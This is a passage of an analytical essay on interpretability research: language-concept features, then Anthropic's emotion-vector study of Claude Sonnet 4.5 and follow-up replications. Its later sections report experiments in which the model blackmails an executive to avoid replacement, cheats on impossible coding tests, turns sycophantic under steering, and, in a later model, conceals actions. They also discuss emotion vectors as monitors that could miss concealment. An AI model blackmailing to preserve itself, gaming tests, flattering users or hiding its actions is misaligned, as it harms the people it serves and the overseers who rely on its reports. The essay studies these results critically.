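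"Female person" would explain the results of the translation experiment as well as "feminine" does. The published examples for gender are all about people, as in "When Sarah was at the park", which the model should continue with "she". English is one of the languages tested, and its nouns don't have grammatical gender. Feature 22860 could be on all 15 lists because of pronouns like "he" and "she".

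The scheme also limited which categories the study could find. Brinkmann and colleagues left out concepts marked in fewer than six languages, which was sensible for a study of what is shared across languages. But Haspelmath's examples of categories that resist comparison, such as German's strong and weak adjectives, occur in few languages. A model could have many such categories without any of them appearing in the results.

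*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) reports features that are active mainly on text in a single language. Ablating them considerably reduced the model's ability in that language and hardly affected its ability in other languages.

The two results are compatible, because a model can have both kinds of feature and each study was designed to find one kind. But a feature that is active on French text in general may only mark the text as French, and ablating it could damage French grammar even if the feature encodes no grammar. To show that a model has a separate concept of the French plural, researchers would need to find a feature that distinguishes *clés* from *clé* but not "keys" from "key", and show that French agreement depends on it.

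Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that the model's internal common language may consist of concepts rather than English words, though they expect those concepts to be biased towards English. Grammarians once described other languages using categories that suited Latin, writing, for example, that Swahili expresses the accusative by word order. A model trained mostly on English might likewise process Turkish using a category that fits English better. The shared feature would then belong to the model, but "plural" would describe its use in English more accurately than its use in Turkish.

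## A claim judged by all the tests: emotion concepts in Claude

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published an unusually complete claim that a model has certain concepts. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotion concepts such as "desperate" and "calm" as directions in its activations, and that these directions influence its behaviour. The researchers call the result "functional emotions", meaning behaviour that is modelled on how people act under the influence of an emotion and driven by representations of emotion concepts.

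Emotions are a harder case than grammatical number because English speakers agree that "keys" is plural but may disagree about whether an email is desperate or merely urgent.

### From stories to vectors

The researchers began with 171 English words for emotions. For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote stories about a character who felt that emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. This produced 205,200 stories in all. The researchers told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so it had to convey the emotion through things like actions, bodily sensations and dialogue.

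The researchers then ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations, starting from the 50th token (word or piece of a word) of each story. If m is the average for one emotion and m̄ the average over all 171, the raw vector for that emotion is

u = m − m̄

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. To reduce other unrelated influences, the researchers also collected activations on emotionally neutral dialogues. They found the main directions p₁, p₂, … in which these varied, enough to account for half of the variation, and removed them from each vector:

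v = u − (u · p₁)p₁ − (u · p₂)p₂ − …

Most of the experiments used a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

### What activates the vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested the vectors on a large collection of other documents. The passages that activated each vector most strongly illustrated the corresponding emotion. The vectors also raised the probability of related words. For example, the "desperate" vector made "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely.

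The researchers next tested 12 user messages that suggested an emotion without naming it. One user had lost a dog after fourteen years, and another had a burglar at the door and a dying phone. The vector for the suggested emotion was generally active just before the model's reply. The "loving" vector was active in all 12 cases, which they connect with the model's tendency to answer with empathy.

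A third test changed only the dose in a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain and wanted advice. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a shorter account of the work, "afraid" became more active and "calm" less active as the dose became dangerous. In another version, the user felt great and wanted more Tylenol at either dose, but "terrified" was still more active in the later layers after 8,000 mg than after 1,000 mg.

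### Preferences

The researchers then asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and turned its choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465 and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583. Across the activities, the score correlated at 0.71 with the activation of "blissful" and at −0.74 with that of "hostile".

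To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered the model while it read half of the activities. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would go from choosing an activity half the time to choosing it 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, a vector's correlation with preference in the first experiment predicted the effect of steering with it in the second (r = 0.85).

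The first correlation depends considerably on harmful activities. Without the 16 activities the paper classes as misaligned or unsafe, the correlation for "blissful" falls from 0.71 to about 0.49, recalculated from the paper's list of scores and activations. The vector still correlates with preference among ordinary activities, but part of the original figure came from the difference between ordinary and harmful ones.

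### Blackmail, cheating and flattery

Some experiments test for misbehaviour. In one, the model plays an email assistant that learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write code that passes tests no honest solution can pass. Cheating on such tests is a form of "reward hacking". The table shows results for one blackmail scenario and one coding task, with steering at 5% of the typical activation size.

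| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Over seven coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. The same change in steering for "calm" lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. The blackmail results come from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognized the test too often to blackmail anyone.

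Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users. Steering away from them reduced this but made the model harsher. One user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence, but steering it towards "loving" led it to praise the user's "extraordinary intuition".

### Decodability

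The Tylenol prompts are the best evidence that the model's activations contain more about emotion than the words alone supply, since the two versions differ only in a number. In the other tests, the words could explain more of the result. A story about a nervous character can avoid the word "nervous" and still contain phrases associated with it, such as "sweaty palms."

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model not trained as an assistant. The main axis along which the vectors differed correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with the 0.81 that Sofroniew and colleagues found. But the correlation was already 0.48 in Gemma's word embeddings, before the model had processed any context. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected simple word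 embeddings to show a similar structure, and they present their own analysis of that structure as a sanity check.

Hollowell also tried the 12 messages. The matching vector was not the most active of the 171 for any of them. After correcting for the fact that some vectors are always more active than others, the matching vector was among the top 15 every time, but Hollowell doesn't count this as a success because the correction came after the first test had failed. Hollowell also took the measurement at the end of the user's message, where Sonnet's vectors also predicted the reply less well. The failure is therefore weak evidence about Sonnet, but it shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule.

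A stronger test would use several hundred messages written by people outside the project, readers' judgements of the emotion in each message, and a scoring rule fixed in advance. Conditional probing could then measure how much information about the emotion the activations add beyond the words themselves.

### Coverage

To estimate the recall of the "desperate" vector, researchers would need readers to label a random sample of passages, including mild and unusual cases. Hollowell quotes the original paper's warning that vectors made from stories "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion".

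The vectors may also be less specific than their labels. In Gemma, the vectors for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 most activating passages. Eight of ten vectors for kinds of joy had their highest activation on the same token, a digit in an anonymized name. If Sonnet's vectors overlap as much, 171 labels would greatly overstate the number of emotions the model distinguishes. Passages that readers call "frightened" but not "nervous" would serve as hard negatives for the "nervous" vector.

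About half of Gemma's vectors activated most on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a word like "the", compared with 66% of random directions. The surrounding passages usually did fit the emotion, and a model may well collect information about a sentence at its full stop, so this is less damaging than it seems. The result is still a good reason not to judge a vector by the single word that activates it most.

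### Use

The steering results establish that an experimenter can use these vectors to control important behaviour. The effects are also more specific than a general push towards good or bad moods. The "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, and the "calm" vector reduced blackmail and cheating but increased sycophancy.

How far the model relies on the same vectors without steering is less clear. Across six versions of the blackmail prompt, the "desperate" vector was more active on those that led to more blackmail, even before the model began its answer. But six prompts are very few, and they differed in other ways. Steering away from "desperate" comes closer to a test of normal use, since it eliminated blackmail in the scenario above. However, subtracting a fixed amount can push an activation past neutral, to a value that has effects of its own. An ablation would set the "desperate"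 component to its average on ordinary text and leave everything else unchanged. If blackmail then fell well below 22%, and fell less after the same edit to random directions, the model was probably relying on that component.

A further problem with the preference experiment is that its steering was ten times as strong. Among the 64 activities, the natural activation of "blissful" ranges from −0.019 to 0.038. If these figures are cosine similarities, as in much of the paper, steering at 0.5 added about 13 times the largest natural value. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the model could lose track of the activity at that strength. When they asked it to describe defrauding elderly people, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and didn't mention fraud. At 0.3 it still identified the activity, but called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". So part of the 212-point gain may come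 from the model misreading the options, and results from weaker steering are better evidence about its preferences.

The effect on preferences may also come mostly from pleasantness in general rather than bliss in particular. How well a vector predicted preference depended largely on how pleasant the emotion was (r = 0.76). One could test whether "blissful" adds anything by removing the general direction for pleasantness from each vector and steering with what remains.

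### Transfer

The claim does best on the test of transfer. The vectors came from short stories about people, but they had sensible effects on choices between activities, on computer code and on office emails. If the vectors captured only a style of fiction, we would not expect them to make a model cheat on a programming test.

Within a conversation, however, the model doesn't seem to have a single representation of each emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues made more vectors from dialogues in which the two speakers felt different emotions. The vectors for the current speaker's emotion were much the same whether the speaker was the user, the assistant or an invented person. But the vectors for the *other* speaker's emotion were almost at right angles to them. Steering with the current speaker's "afraid" vector made the model sound frightened, while steering with the other speaker's "afraid" vector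 made it offer reassurance. BERT similarly has separate directions for plural nouns and plural verbs. The model must have some way of relating the two "afraid" vectors, but it would be misleading to call either one "the fear vector".

The effect also depends on the subject of the sentence. When the researchers steered with "angry", the model completed "He feels" with a description of clenched fists and bared teeth. Under the same steering, it completed the first-person prompt as "I feel like I'm functioning properly right now". A linguist testing for compositional consistency would ask whether training the model to speak cautiously about itself explains the whole difference.

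Other models share some of the structure. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, made vectors for two smaller models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Pleasantness was again the main axis, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83. Arousal, or how intense an emotion is, was the second axis in Sonnet but was less stable in these models. Its correlation with human ratings reached 0.45 when Gemma wrote the stories, but never exceeded 0.21 when Apertus did. Neither this study nor Hollowell's tested steering, so they support the claim about structure but not the claim about behaviour.

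The obvious missing experiment is to make the vectors from stories by human authors. Sonnet wrote the stories used to make its own vectors, so the vectors reflect how Sonnet portrays desperate people. Researchers could also move the "desperate" component from a failing coding task into an unrelated email task. As a control, they would do the same with the component from a coding task that was going well.

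### The possibility of error

A vector can misrepresent something only if there is something it is supposed to represent. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that their vectors track the "operative" emotion, the one most relevant to the present context and the upcoming text. That makes errors hard to identify, because almost any activation could be relevant to the next few words. But if the "afraid" vector represents danger to the user, it is clearly wrong when it stays inactive after the user takes a lethal dose.

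This suggests a version of Harding's test. Researchers could collect conversations in which the model fails to warn that a dose is dangerous, and check whether "afraid" is less active there than in conversations where it does warn. If raising "afraid" to its usual level made the model give the missing warning, that would be good evidence that the vector had misrepresented the danger.

The list of activities contains a possible error. "Work on something you find genuinely boring" had a "blissful" activation of 0.023, nearly as high as the 0.027 for creating something novel. Yet its Elo score was 1159, well below the average of 1500. The model may have represented boring work as blissful and used other information to reject it. Or the vector may respond partly to something else, such as long stretches of work, since spending all day on Python code also had an activation of 0.023. One example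 isn't enough to decide between these explanations, but the other 63 activities can also be examined.

### Concepts and emotions

The paper's evidence mostly concerns whether the model has the concept of fear, which is different from being afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues say plainly that their results don't show whether the model feels anything. They also found no persistent emotional state. The vectors follow the emotion that matters at each point in the text, whereas a person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

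The researchers applied a strict standard to their own work when they searched for a persistent state. They trained a probe to recognize a speaker's emotion even when the speaker hid it or talked about something else. The probe was right 39% to 83% of the time, depending on the condition, compared with 7% for guessing. But they rejected it as probably overfitted because the passages that activated it most in ordinary documents had little to do with emotion. A persistent state might still exist in a form that such a probe can't detect.

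In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object even to the word "functional". They argue that fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They see no such reorganization in Claude, and conclude that it "has learned to represent emotional concepts". They therefore come close to agreeing that the model has the concepts.

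Goldenberg and Gross's argument that the model lacks the rest is weaker. They point out that each pass through the network has a fixed structure, but the model's attention still depends on the text. Researchers could measure whether steering towards "afraid" concentrates attention on threatening words, and whether the change lasts after the steering stops. Goldenberg and Gross also think that a consistent vector for each emotion fits badly with the variable patterns found in human brains. But a vector averaged over 1,200 stories would look consistent however much the individual stories varied.

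### Whose categories are they?

The researchers chose the 171 emotion words, and the method would have returned a vector for any other word or phrase, even an arbitrary one. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that the model may be tracking situations rather than emotions. "Desperate" would then be a rough label for a state like "few options left, under pressure", because people often describe such situations in emotional language. Steering would still work whenever the emotion and the situation occurred together.

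Peiris draws mainly on Anthropic's report about a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one case, activation of the "desperate" vector rose while the model was stuck on a task and fell as soon as it found a way forward, even a dishonest one. In another, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became more active as the model presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this odd if the vectors represent emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. But people are often satisfied with proofs that turn out to be wrong, so this case fits both views.

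In the original experiment, steering with "desperate" greatly increased cheating, and the tone stayed composed in the transcript the researchers describe. Another of Peiris's arguments gets this backwards, claiming that the steering changed the tone of the output but not the behaviour. The composed tone is a problem for anyone who expects desperation to be visible, though people can also do desperate things calmly.

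Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done, which Anthropic had analysed with sparse autoencoder features instead. If the vectors were inactive while features for concealment were active, a monitor that relied on emotions would miss dangerous behaviour. This matters because Sofroniew and colleagues suggest using their vectors as such a monitor. But the result wouldn't show what "desperate" represents when it *is* active. For that, researchers need stories in which the emotion and the situation come apart:

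| Story | If the vector represents desperation | If it represents a lack of options |
|---|---|---|
| A prisoner with no way out is at peace | Inactive | Active |
| A gambler with many ways out is frantic | Active | Inactive |

The evidence is mixed. The "terrified" vector tracked the dangerous dose rather than the user's good mood. This is what we would expect if it represents the situation, but it could also reflect the assistant's alarm. When users insulted the model and it answered calmly, the "angry" vector from the stories stayed inactive, even though insults typically provoke anger. A separate vector, made from dialogues in which people hid their anger, was active instead.

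Human emotion words can still be useful as comparative concepts in Haspelmath's sense, even if the model's own categories have different boundaries. Anyone who knows what "desperate" and "calm" mean could have guessed which one would increase blackmail. Other results were harder to predict from the words. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger made the model expose the affair to the whole company, and reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. Those results make sense in human terms in hindsight, but the opposite results would also have been easy to explain. Supporters of each description could write down what it predicts for new tasks before anyone runs them, especially for tasks like the prisoner's and the gambler's, where the predictions differ.
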